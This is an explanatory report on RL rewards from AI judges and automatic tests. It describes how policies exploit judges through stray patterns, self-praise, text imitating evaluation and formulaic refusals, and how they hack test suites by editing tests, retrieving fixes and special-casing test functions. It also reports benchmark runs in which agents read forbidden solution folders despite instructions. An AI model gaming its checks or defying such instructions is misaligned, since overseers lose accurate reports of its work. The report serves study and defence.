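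| Result, in percent | As rated | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI labels beat baseline | 71 | 59 |
| Summaries: human labels beat baseline | 73 | 61 |
| Summaries: AI labels beat human labels | 50 | 47 |
| Helpful dialogue: AI labels beat baseline | 63 | 61 |
| Helpful dialogue: human labels beat baseline | 64 | 61 |
| Helpful dialogue: AI labels beat human labels | 52 | 50 |
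| Harmless answers: baseline | 64 | 64 |
| Harmless answers: human labels | 76 | 78 |
| Harmless answers: AI labels | 88 | 91 |

AI labels did as well as human labels on the first two tasks and better on the third. The length correction estimates how the raters would have chosen between answers of equal length. It removes more than half of the apparent gain in summarization for both kinds of label.

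Using the judge's scores directly as the reward worked at least as well as training a reward model on its labels. With the smallest PaLM 2 model as the judge, people preferred the summaries from direct scoring to the baseline 74 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for those from the reward model. In helpful dialogue, the policy improved even though the judge was the same model it started from, which suggests that a model can recognize some good answers it does not reliably write.

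The reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human choices. In helpful dialogue, they were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for those trained on human labels. This difference had no visible effect on the policies. But the researchers chose each final policy from four promising stages of training, using another model's ratings and their own inspection. They compared the two kinds of label only at moderate levels of optimization, so the experiment cannot show which would have failed first under stronger optimization.

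"RLAIF vs. RLHF" estimates a cost of 6 cents per AI label, based on GPT-4's prices at the time, and 67 cents per human label, based on the list price of Google's labelling service. These estimates exclude the cost of training human raters and setting up the AI judge.

### How accurate are judges?

In the same study, the best AI labels for summaries matched human choices 78 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another 73 to 77 percent of the time. This comparison favors the AI judge, because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the human rater had expressed high confidence. For helpful dialogue, the best AI labels matched human choices 69 percent of the time. Agreement also depended on the judge's size. The smallest judge matched human choices on summaries only 63 percent of the time, and in 56 percent of pairs it chose the answer in the same position before and after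 the researchers swapped the order.

In more recent studies, judges' accuracy depends heavily on whether they can consult a correct answer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, gave judges a reference answer for each mathematics problem. The six judges they measured had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on right and on wrong answers) of 93 to 99 percent. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, withheld the reference answer. On school mathematics, judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters rated a randomly chosen correct solution above an incorrect one only 68 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

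On matters of opinion, AI judges are assessed by how closely they agree with people. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compares a judge's ratings of harmful behavior in 150 responses with those of the paper's three authors. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the judge scored 0.786 and a human rater 0.807. The judge was more lenient than the raters on some kinds of response, so the authors trust it more for tracking changes during training than for measuring absolute levels of harm. The sample was also small and covered a narrow task.

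*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025), a survey, concludes that judges that write a critique before scoring typically outperform those that output only a number, if both start from the same model. Models that reason better also tend to judge better, especially in mathematics and coding. But many reward models become less accurate when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. This is a problem for specialist fields, where replacing human experts would save the most money but checking the judge requires those same experts. The survey also warns that a judge's accuracy on a benchmark may not predict its usefulness in RL.

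### What a million judgments cost

If a judge reads a rollout of 20,000 tokens, or about 15,000 words, and writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, one judgment costs 33 cents at $15 per million tokens, the Grok 4 price that Mechanize used. A million judgments cost $330,000. The true cost would probably be lower, because providers usually charge less for the tokens a model reads than for those it writes.

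A person who reads 250 words a minute needs an hour to read the same rollout, and two hours to compare two. The pay in the study by Wen and colleagues works out at $30 to $60 an hour, so a million human comparisons would cost $60 million to $120 million. The AI judge could compare the same pairs in both orders for about $1.3 million.

A reward model can learn from far fewer than a million human comparisons of this length, so no developer would buy that many. But even 20,000 would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million, several times as much as having the AI judge score a million rollouts directly.

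Small judges cost much less. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran judges with up to 14 billion parameters on their own hardware. Their reasoning judges used 32 Nvidia A100 chips for about 120 hours to score at least 1.2 million short answers. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $7,700, or less than a cent per judgment. Training the policy took another 32 chips, so the judge doubled the hardware needed. A developer can avoid much of this cost by choosing a smaller judge or one that does not reason, but such judges are often easier to exploit.

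### Accurate judges with exploitable errors

An error that almost never occurs in a judge's test set can become common during training, because RL changes which answers the policy writes.

Lyu and colleagues gave AI judges 14 kinds of worthless answer, including stray symbols and phrases that introduce an argument without giving one, and measured how often each judge accepted them as correct. One judge, with an overall accuracy of 97.9 percent, accepted two of these kinds on more than 60 percent of problems.

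For training to reinforce such an answer, the policy has to produce it and the judge has to accept it. The expected number of rewards per training step, which the researchers call the exposure, is

$$N \cdot p \cdot \mathrm{FPR}$$

where $N$ is the number of rollouts per step, $p$ is the share of rollouts with the pattern and FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 rollouts, a pattern in 2 percent of them and an acceptance rate of 60 percent, the judge rewards about three worthless answers per step.

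The policy learned an exploit in 12 of the main runs. The first exploit it learned was always the pattern with the highest exposure, but it was the pattern the judge accepted most readily in only six of those runs. High overall accuracy did not prevent exploitation. On hard problems, policies exploited the judge with 97.9 percent accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a judge with 93.3 percent accuracy in only one of three.

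No policy learned an exploit on easy problems. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so a reward counts for more when it is rare in its group. If the judge accepts one answer out of eight, that answer gets a weight of about 2.5 in the update. If it accepts six, each gets about 0.5. On a hard problem, a worthless answer may be the only one the judge accepts, and the update then makes it much more probable.

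The researchers had planted these patterns in the policy by adding them to its training examples. Before that, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy had produced them in 19 of about 175,000 responses, and three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often a policy would discover such answers on its own.

Judges also have milder biases that ordinary answers can trigger. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that policies trained with rubrics have exploited judges through length, flattery and self-praise. In such cases several biases are usually present at once, and nobody knows the true quality of the answers. The researchers therefore built a judge with a known bias. They gave a policy with 4 billion parameters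 its normal rubric score, plus a bonus whenever its answer had a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, blessings, self-praise and a fixed format.

In six of eight settings, the policy learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus stayed flat or fell. On a test of health advice, training without a bonus raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. These figures measure the effect of a deliberately added bias of a chosen size, so they do not show how biased ordinary judges are.

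Policies began to exploit a bias sooner if the favored feature often appeared in successful answers. On a dataset for following instructions, the favored words were slightly more common in successful answers early in training, and the policy began to exploit them around step 116. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, and the policy began to exploit it around step 478. A policy would probably exploit a bias towards length early for the same reason.

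Judges may also favor text from their own family of models, as Panickssery, Bowman and Feng argued in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). Liu, Yu and colleagues avoided using a Qwen model as their gold judge because they were training Qwen models as judges. This bias distorts comparisons between models of different families, but its effect within a single RL run is less obvious. If the judge adds the same bonus to every rollout for a prompt, the bonus disappears when GRPO subtracts the group average. The bias changes the policy only if some rollouts resemble the judge's own writing more than others do.

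### When the judge is weaker than the policy

A developer who uses last year's model to judge this year's may have a judge weaker than the policy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this case at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The judge voted eight times on each solution without seeing an answer key, and the reward was the share of favorable votes. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

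The policy's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The judge also became steadily worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. About 30 percent of the way through training, roughly 90 percent of solutions contained text that imitated the evaluation process. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

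Training on the answer key reached 77.3 percent accuracy. Training with the weaker judge had therefore produced more than half as much improvement by the time accuracy peaked. But on a task without an answer key, the developer would see only the rising reward and would not know when to stop training.

The researchers then weakened the judge further by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The policy exploited this judge sooner. The change both reduced the judge's absolute ability and widened the gap between judge and policy, so the result does not show which of the two led to the earlier exploitation.

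If only the judge's own quality matters, a good judge can supervise several generations of models, but if the gap between judge and policy matters, every stronger policy needs a stronger judge. Wang tried to separate the two effects by training policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against judges that, with one exception, were at least as large as the policy.

Judges much larger than the policy also failed. When a judge six times its size graded the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57 to 91 percent, while the policy's accuracy on new problems fell from 33 to 25 percent. The best of the main judges, with 7 billion parameters, accepted about half of the wrong answers late in training, and the other judges accepted at least three quarters. Many of these answers were fluent solutions with a single arithmetic mistake. Grading with an answer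 key raised the larger policy's accuracy by about 5 points but did not detectably improve the smaller one's, so the judge was probably not the smaller policy's only limitation.

Judges that were more accurate before training were fooled less thoroughly. One planned comparison also contradicted the idea that the gap between policy and judge determines how soon the fooling begins. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy began fooling a judge six times its size 2.6 times sooner than the larger policy began fooling one five times its size. But with only 12 combinations of policy and judge, the study could not statistically separate the effect of the judge's accuracy from that of the gap. In the only case where the judge was smaller than the policy, both could solve about the same number of problems. The policy began fooling that judge after 18 steps, compared with 17 for a similarly accurate judge of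 the policy's own size.

### Better judges and human audits

Judges improve as language models improve, and a judge that reasons before scoring may notice errors it would otherwise miss. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested this with gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges on its scores and used these judges to train policies to follow general instructions.

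Policies trained against judges that scored immediately showed the familiar pattern of rising training reward and falling gold score. Giving these judges rubrics written by the gold judge did not solve the problem. Policies trained against reasoning judges achieved high gold scores, and a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters worked better than one with 14 billion that scored immediately. The two kinds of judge had differed much less on a fixed test set, so a developer choosing by benchmark accuracy could easily have missed the reasoning judges' advantage.

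The successful policies, however, had learned to give a formulaic answer that declined the request and persuaded the judge that declining was correct. This worked on the gold judge even though the researchers had added an instruction to guard against answers designed to win high scores. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where one 8-billion-parameter policy beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90 percent of creative writing comparisons. Reasoning had made the training judge agree more closely with the gold judge, but the policies exploited a weakness that both judges shared. Human raters would probably have judged these policies to be failures.

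Kenton and colleagues had more success by giving the judge extra information. In their debate method, the policy also plays a critic, which argues that the solution is wrong and earns whatever reward the solver loses. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, closing 45 percent of the gap to training on the answer key, and did not fall as training continued. With the weakened judge, letting the solver reply to the critic helped further. But in early trials the critic also exploited the judge, winning almost every case with long criticisms until the researchers limited their length. Debate also took more training steps to reach its peak accuracy. The policy learned to hack the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions, as human raters usually do, than when it scored them one at a time.

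Human audits could catch some of the remaining errors. People could check only the cases on which several judges disagree or a single judge's votes are split. This saves time on answers that are clearly good or bad, but it misses any exploit that convinces every judge. Random checks can include such exploits. If 1 percent of accepted answers contain an exploit, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. At the rates Wen and colleagues paid for three-minute judgments, these checks would cost $450 to $900. The auditor must still recognize the exploit, which may take an expert when the answer is wrong but persuasive.

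Developers can also audit the judge before training. Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 samples from the starting policy, about 5 percent of the rollouts in one of their runs, and tested how often the judge accepted each known exploit. In four runs, they blocked one exploit by rule and predicted which of the others the policy would use first. In three of the runs, the policy turned to the exploit they had predicted. However, the audit covers only exploits that someone has thought to include.

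## Do automatic checks avoid the problem?

Policies exploit AI judges and reward models by finding errors that these models learned from their training data. An automatic check isn't trained, so it has no errors of this kind. It can also score a rollout in seconds at almost no cost. According to its 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without neural reward models because its researchers had found that a policy may hack such models during large-scale RL, and that retraining them takes extra resources and complicates the process. They used simple rules to check the answer and its format instead.

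Such checks still cover only what their authors thought to test.

### What a test can miss

An automatic test can accept a wrong solution (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts customers by age. The only test supplies Ann (30), Bob (25) and Cy (30), in that order, and expects Bob, Ann, Cy. A function that ignores age and moves the second customer to the front passes. A function that sorts by age but puts Cy before Ann fails, although the user said nothing about ties.

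In RL, tests that accept wrong work reinforce it, and tests that reject correct work discourage it. If the tests for a task reject every correct solution, only wrong solutions can earn a reward, so the policy can learn only a hack from that task. Tests that reject at least some correct work are common on hard tasks. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, cites an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. At least 59.4 percent of the 138 hard tasks in the audit had tests that rejected correct solutions.

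Such errors are less likely in mathematics. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Countdown-Code* that matching the final answer is nearly the same as achieving the true goal, although a policy can still reach the right number by faulty reasoning. In programming, a policy may be able to edit the tests, look up the published fix or write code that works only on the tested inputs.

### The Qwen Team's three requirements

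*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen Team, sets out three requirements for a verifier. Scalability means that developers can produce the reward cheaply enough for training. Faithfulness means that the reward reflects what the user wants rather than a narrow substitute. Robustness means that the verifier remains accurate on unusual and adversarial outputs, even as the policy improves against it.

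The team claims that most existing verifiers meet only two of these requirements. Unit tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover little of what the user wants. AI judges are scalable and faithful, but a stronger policy can exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust but too scarce to score millions of rollouts. This is a rule of thumb, and the team's own results suggest that unit tests are less robust than it implies.

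The team built verifiers for four kinds of programming work:

| Work | Verifier | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in existing projects | Unit tests, with a filter for faulty tasks and a monitor for cheating | Hacked solutions fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent |
| Building web pages | An AI judge that sees recordings of the page in use | Score in human evaluation rose from 78 to 84 |
| Everyday coding assistance | Engineers' reactions to the assistant, labelled by a model | Score on one private benchmark rose by 13.3 points |
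| Long software projects | An agent that inspects the code and compares it with the specification | Selected better training data than random choice |

For bug fixing, the team automatically generated tasks from programmers' changes to public projects. Each test had to fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, but this rule doesn't ensure that the test matches the written request. Some requests were only a few words long or referred to private discussions, and some tests checked behavior unrelated to the request. The team had an AI agent look for such faults. Tasks that a policy never solved were faulty much more often than tasks it usually solved, so some of the unsolved tasks' apparent difficulty came from bad instructions or tests. Removing faulty tasks improved RL results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

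The team had also deleted later changes from each project's history, since these could reveal the fix, and cut off internet access for tasks that did not need it. Even so, rollouts that retrieved parts of an existing solution passed 72 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for all rollouts. Rollouts that tampered with the testing program passed 41 percent of the time.

To discourage such shortcuts, the team added a monitor that read each rollout's commands, file accesses and network requests, and lowered the reward when they matched a known pattern of cheating. An AI reviewer regularly examined new rollouts and added any new tricks to the known patterns. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed the tests with a monitored shortcut fell from 28.57 percent without the monitor to 0.56 percent with it. The share that passed without a monitored shortcut rose from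 40.22 to 60.53 percent.

The overall pass rate, which is the sum of the two shares, fell from 68.8 to 61.1 percent. A developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the policy that cheated more.

The Qwen Team measured its own system and used the same monitor to penalize hacks and to count them. Any shortcut the monitor misses counts as a clean solution, and training against a monitor favors such shortcuts. The regular updates make this less likely, but only an independent check of the solutions counted as clean could show how much of the 20-point gain is real.

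Monitoring is also harder when no test can define success. For web pages, the team first used AI judges that looked at code and screenshots, and the policies learned to earn higher scores by writing longer and longer code. The team then had a program click and type through each page in a browser, and gave the judge recordings of this. With this judge, test scores were higher and code length stayed stable. The judge is still a model, but extra code no longer helps if the page doesn't work.

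Feedback from engineers has a different weakness, because they usually responded to good work by asking for the next thing instead of praising it. The team labelled about 536,000 exchanges between engineers and a coding assistant and found negative reactions in 20 percent and positive ones in only 3.5 percent, excluding the messages that set the initial task. Still, engineers could often see whether the code worked, which makes their reactions more reliable than a user's approval of flattering advice.

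### The same tests against a stronger attacker

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward function can stay effective as policies improve. Rajan's audit partly tests this claim, because it keeps the tests the same and changes the model that attacks them.

Rajan took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked a model to write patches, or code changes, that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. The model saw the bug report, the relevant tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, the fix the project's programmers had adopted. Rajan then ran each passing patch alongside the reference patch on 6 to 12 further inputs and counted a task as hackable if the two patches behaved differently.

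With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 tasks (22.4 percent) were hackable. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, an average of 57.8 percent were hackable over three runs. One accepted patch changed the program's behavior only when it detected that particular test functions were running. Another returned the word "memoryview" for any input of that type.

These percentages include some patches that may be acceptable alternatives to the reference patch. If we count only differences on inputs that the bug report describes, the rates are 8.2 percent for the weaker attacker and 21.8 percent for the stronger one. Access to the reference patch also helped the attacker. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 could hack 32.0 percent of tasks by the broader count. The sample is small and comes from only two software projects, so the absolute rates may not hold elsewhere, but the increase from the weaker attacker to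 the stronger one is large by either count.

Whether a test is good enough depends on the model it scores. A model may be able to exploit a test suite that its predecessor could not. Rerunning the original validation would not reveal the problem, because the tests still reject the old code and accept the reference patch. The developer has to try to exploit the tests again, using a model at least as capable as the new one.

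The attackers had been told to cheat, so their success shows that cheating can pass the tests, but not how often a policy would cheat in training. Rajan also examined solutions that other people had selected for training because they passed the tests. In one public dataset, an AI reviewer judged 6.9 percent of 873 solutions that differed from the reference patch to be wrong. The figure was 5.4 percent in a second dataset and 2.3 percent in a third, where the sample was different and the review was stricter. No person checked the AI reviewer's verdicts.

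Some checks held up much better than others. Sonnet 5.5 could hack 23 of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2, even though the benchmark's maintainers had spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing faulty tasks. It could hack only 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1. An agent given up to an hour per task found no hacks in 61 scientific tasks.

### Repairing the tests

Extra tests written by a model to prevent reward hacking can be wrong themselves. In Rajan's experiment, 61.9 percent of such tests with a clear result failed on the reference patch, so adding them would have made the checks reject correct solutions instead of accepting incorrect ones. AI judges were poor at noticing the faulty tests. In one run, the judge reported that the new tests had repaired 7 of 8 hackable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

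Rajan got better results with a stricter rule, which kept a new test only if the reference patch passed it and the wrong patch failed it. This produced valid tests for 290 of the 324 wrong patches that a wider search had found in the first training dataset. The rule requires a correct solution, which developers may not have for the hardest tasks.

Checking tests is cheap when a reference exists. On SWE-bench Verified, the model calls used for the attacks and comparisons cost $14.36 in total, less than a tenth of the lowest usual price of a single RL task. Cost is therefore unlikely to be the reason such tests go unchecked.

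It is less clear how much the repairs improve a trained model. Rajan cites a preregistered experiment by Chuyifei Zhang on short Python problems, in which leaky tests changed performance on new problems by only 0.20 points. Better tests would have helped little in that setting, so test errors were hardly what limited training. A policy that rarely exploits loopholes may learn well from a flawed test.

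### How a few cheating examples spread

A policy is more likely to look for loopholes if it has already seen examples of cheating. Khalifa and colleagues studied this with a small task based on the number game Countdown. The model gets several numbers and a target, and must combine the numbers into an expression that equals the target. It receives one file for the solution and another for the test, and can rewrite both. It earns the proxy reward if its solution passes the test, even if it has changed the test. A separate program determines the gold reward by checking the arithmetic against the original problem. The researchers did not use the gold reward in training.

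They first applied RL directly to eight models, with up to 8 billion parameters. Only two learned to hack. The other six got better at the arithmetic, even though they could have rewritten the test.

The researchers then prepared models for RL by training them on solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, a common way to give smaller models a head start. When o4-mini could not solve a problem, it sometimes changed the test so that it always passed. As is common, the researchers kept only solutions that passed, which let the cheating ones through. About 1.2 percent of the 15,599 remaining examples were cheats.

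After this preparation, the models still almost never hacked. But during RL, several learned to hack within 100 steps. The worst two, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, both hacked in over 96 percent of attempts in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B, which is similar in size, hardly hacked at all, and two smaller models stayed below 20 percent.

A comparison run suggests that the cheating examples caused the hacking. When Khalifa and colleagues removed them before training Qwen2.5-7B, the hack rate stayed near zero throughout RL and the model solved about 78 percent of the problems, the best result of all their remedies. Penalizing detected tampering during RL kept hacking below 20 percent and let the model's arithmetic recover. Telling the model not to change the tests also reduced hacking, but the stricter of two such warnings cut the share of correct answers to zero.

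The habit partly carried over to other programming problems. An AI monitor judged that 3 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests on the benchmark HumanEval were hacks before training on the Countdown task, and 38 percent were afterward. The model now wrote the expected answers into its code, a different trick from the one it had practiced. A developer who screens training examples with the same flawed test that later supplies the reward would get no warning, because the original cheats passed that test.

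### Combining checks with demonstrations

A check could be harder to exploit if the answer also had to resemble good work. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, train a second model, the discriminator, to distinguish the policy's answers from a set of demonstrations. The reward is

$$R = V \cdot D$$

where $V$ is 1 if the answer passes the automatic check and 0 if it fails, and $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer came from the demonstrations. An answer that looks right but fails the check earns nothing, and one that passes by an unusual route earns little.

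The discriminator keeps learning during training, so a trick becomes less profitable as it spreads. In the ideal case, it gives an answer of a certain type the score

$$D = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \pi}$$

where $\rho$ is how common that type is among the demonstrations and $\pi$ is how common it is among the policy's answers. If 10 percent of the demonstrations cheat and 90 percent of the policy's answers do, cheating scores 0.1 and honest work scores 0.9.

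Damani and colleagues tried the method on Countdown-Code with a 3-billion-parameter model. The hack rate was 1 percent, compared with over 96 percent for RL with the automatic check alone, and the share of problems the model really solved rose from 20 to 60 percent. A KL penalty alone did not prevent hacking at any strength they tried.

The model o4-mini generated the demonstrations in this test, and 10 percent of them contained cheating. Under the formula above, the penalty on cheating disappears once the policy's cheating rate falls to that same level. The measured rate was 1 percent, lower than the formula predicts, so it would be risky to count on the same result with other faulty demonstrations.

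For their bug-fixing experiment, the researchers used about 22,000 programs that people had corrected. The combined reward raised accuracy from 50 to 65 percent, and the policy made small changes, as the human programmers had. With the tests as the only reward, the policy reached similar accuracy but tended to rewrite whole programs, which makes a fix harder to review.

The method requires demonstrations, which can be expensive, and it reintroduces a scorer with learned errors. In another experiment, the discriminator read complete stories and relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. Giving the discriminator short descriptions instead made training steadier. Damani and colleagues say they reduced their method's instability but did not eliminate it.

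### How little one result teaches

Even a perfect check tells the policy very little if it reports only pass or fail. The essay *Bits per sample*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, uses a standard formula for the information in such a result. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, one attempt conveys at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The formula averages the surprise of a success and the surprise of a failure, each weighted by how often it occurs. A success at $p = 0.001$ would be very informative, worth about 10 bits, but it happens once in a thousand attempts. The other 999 results are failures that the policy could have predicted. The average is 0.0114 bits.

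The table below adds the cost of a million-token attempt at $15 per million tokens, the price Mechanize used in its estimate. Developers who run their own models probably pay less.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Attempts per bit | Cost per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 | 1 | $15 |
| 10 percent | 0.47 | 2 | $32 |
| 1 percent | 0.081 | 12 | $190 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.0114 | 88 | $1,300 |

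By contrast, showing the policy a correct answer that it would give only once in a thousand attempts conveys about 10 bits, nearly 900 times as much as an average attempt.

Rare success also makes training erratic, because GRPO learns from differences in reward between rollouts for the same prompt. With eight rollouts per prompt, over 99 percent of groups contain both a success and a failure when the success rate is 50 percent, but fewer than 1 percent do when it is 1 in 1,000. At the lower rate, most groups provide no learning signal, and an occasional success causes a sudden large update.

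Developers can reduce this problem by choosing easier tasks. Some buyers of RL tasks require a success rate of at least 2 percent. At 2 percent, an attempt conveys 0.14 bits, about 12 times as much as at 0.1 percent. As the policy improves, it reaches this rate on harder tasks. But someone has to create tasks at every level of difficulty.

### Does this make long tasks too expensive?

Longer tasks provide less information per unit of computing, as Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). When a model learns to predict text, each token provides about 3 bits of information for most of the training, by his estimate. In RL, a reasoning problem that takes 10,000 tokens provides at most one bit, at the end. Ord guesses that a model might need a million tokens for a software task that would take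 a person an hour or two, and the task would still provide at most one bit. He estimates that the shift to RL reduced the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

Ord points out several weaknesses in his argument. The figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and neither kind of training has to reach its limit. A check can also give partial credit, which conveys more than one bit. And information varies in value. Whether a program works matters more to its user than the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, though a model learning to predict text gets feedback on both.

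*Bits per sample* similarly defends RL on the grounds that its few bits concern the tasks developers want the model to perform. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's large gains on the AIME support this, because RL gave the model far less information than pretraining had. Ord suggests that the drawback may instead be narrowness, with models improving greatly on the tasks they practice and less on everything else.

In a second essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts that RL needs 10,000 times as much computing to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much when it answers. He linked this to the shortage of information. A commenter replied that if RL needed a constant multiple of the computing, the gains would come later, but each further gain would not require more computing relative to the last. That would happen only if the information per unit of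 computing fell during training.

Longer attempts could have this effect. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, total computing grows with the square of that number, so 100 times as much computing allows only 10 times as many attempts. Ord accepted that the lack of information could explain only part of the pattern he had found.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes the pattern itself. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computing axis of the main chart, and Ord had to estimate slopes from only a few points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one study Epoch AI cites, an improved method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each increase in computing, though at a much smaller scale than OpenAI's models. This reply does not affect the argument about bits per attempt, but it weakens the evidence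 that the shortage has already made RL a poor investment.

Developers can also ask for feedback before the end of a task. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a model scores the policy's progress at every step. On a robot-control benchmark, training with a single reward at the end took about 1.8 times as many steps to reach the same success rate. In a second experiment, where the policy learned only from its own current attempts, the ratio was about 1.1. These gains are tiny compared with the theoretical shortage of information, so either most of what the scores add is redundant or the number of bits was not the main limit. Because the scores come from a model, the policy can also exploit that model's learned errors at every step.

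## How often do current models hack their rewards?

A model's measured hack rate depends heavily on the test. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran the same four models through three tests of reward hacking. The models hacked 78 to 100 percent of the tasks on ImpossibleBench, at most 2 percent on EvilGenie, and 23 to 45 percent on the researchers' own benchmark. The ranking also changed between tests. GLM-5.2, an openly available model, hacked most often of the four on the researchers' benchmark and least often on ImpossibleBench.

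One reason is that the tests give models different opportunities to cheat. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini built ImpossibleBench by changing the tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradict the task descriptions. A model that follows the description fails, so any pass counts as a hack. The benchmark therefore measures how often models cheat when that is the only way to pass. Ordinary benchmarks can have a similar flaw. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that reject correct solutions in most of the hard tasks it examined. Still, most tasks can be passed without cheating, so the 78 percent figure is not the share of ordinary work that a model fakes.

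Researchers also disagree about what to count as reward hacking. Some count only cheating that leads to a pass, some count opening a forbidden file, and some count searching for a file that isn't there. The measured rate depends on the wording of the prompt too.

All three benchmarks test finished models, so a hack affects only the score. During training, a successful hack earns reward, and the update makes that hack more likely. The amount of hacking can also change quickly during training, as it did in some of the models that Khalifa and colleagues had prepared with a few cheating examples. Testing a finished model also can't show whether it learned to hunt for answers during RL or from its pretraining text.

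### Planted loopholes

Researchers usually have to judge from an agent's actions whether it cheated, and both people and AI judges get this wrong. Roth and colleagues avoided this problem by planting a loophole and recording its use. They took 89 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of programming and system administration in which an agent works by typing commands. They added a folder to each environment with the task's reference solution and hidden tests, along with software that recorded every access to those files. The software doesn't detect other kinds of cheating, so the measured cheating rates are lower bounds.

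They ran five models with five versions of the prompt, which gave increasingly specific warnings. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid an information leak | Avoid solution and test files | Don't read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
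| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

With fewer than 90 tasks, a rate of 31 percent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 may be chance, as may the increase in Gemini's rate after the mildest warning. The three commercial models also ran in their own companies' software, which may have affected the results. But the margin of error is too small to explain why Gemini kept reading the files in about half its runs after a warning about leaks, when the other models had nearly stopped.

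Roth and colleagues consider the mildest warning the most realistic condition, because a developer can tell a model not to cheat but can't name a loophole that nobody has found yet.

The hacking rates in runs without a warning in the prompt are harder to interpret. The researchers say a note in the folder told agents to keep out, but the text they reproduce only identifies the contents as reference solutions and test files. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 read a test file that contained the full solution, disclosed this in its final report, and offered to redo the work without it. This counts as a hack, though the user would not have been deceived. Runs where the prompt forbade reading the folder are clearer. Gemini copied a file out of it anyway, and GLM-5.2 ran the files inside and afterward reasoned that the instruction banned only reading them.

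Agents hacked more on harder tasks. In half of the runs with any hacking, the first hack came in the first quarter of the run. An agent that looks around its working folder at the start will find the planted files before it has time to get stuck.

### Searching for an existing fix

Agents behave differently when no answer is available. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) took its tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, whose programmers had already fixed each problem. Gui removed all later changes from the project's history, cut off internet access and let the agents read files but not change them. The agents could still search for the published fix but could not find it.

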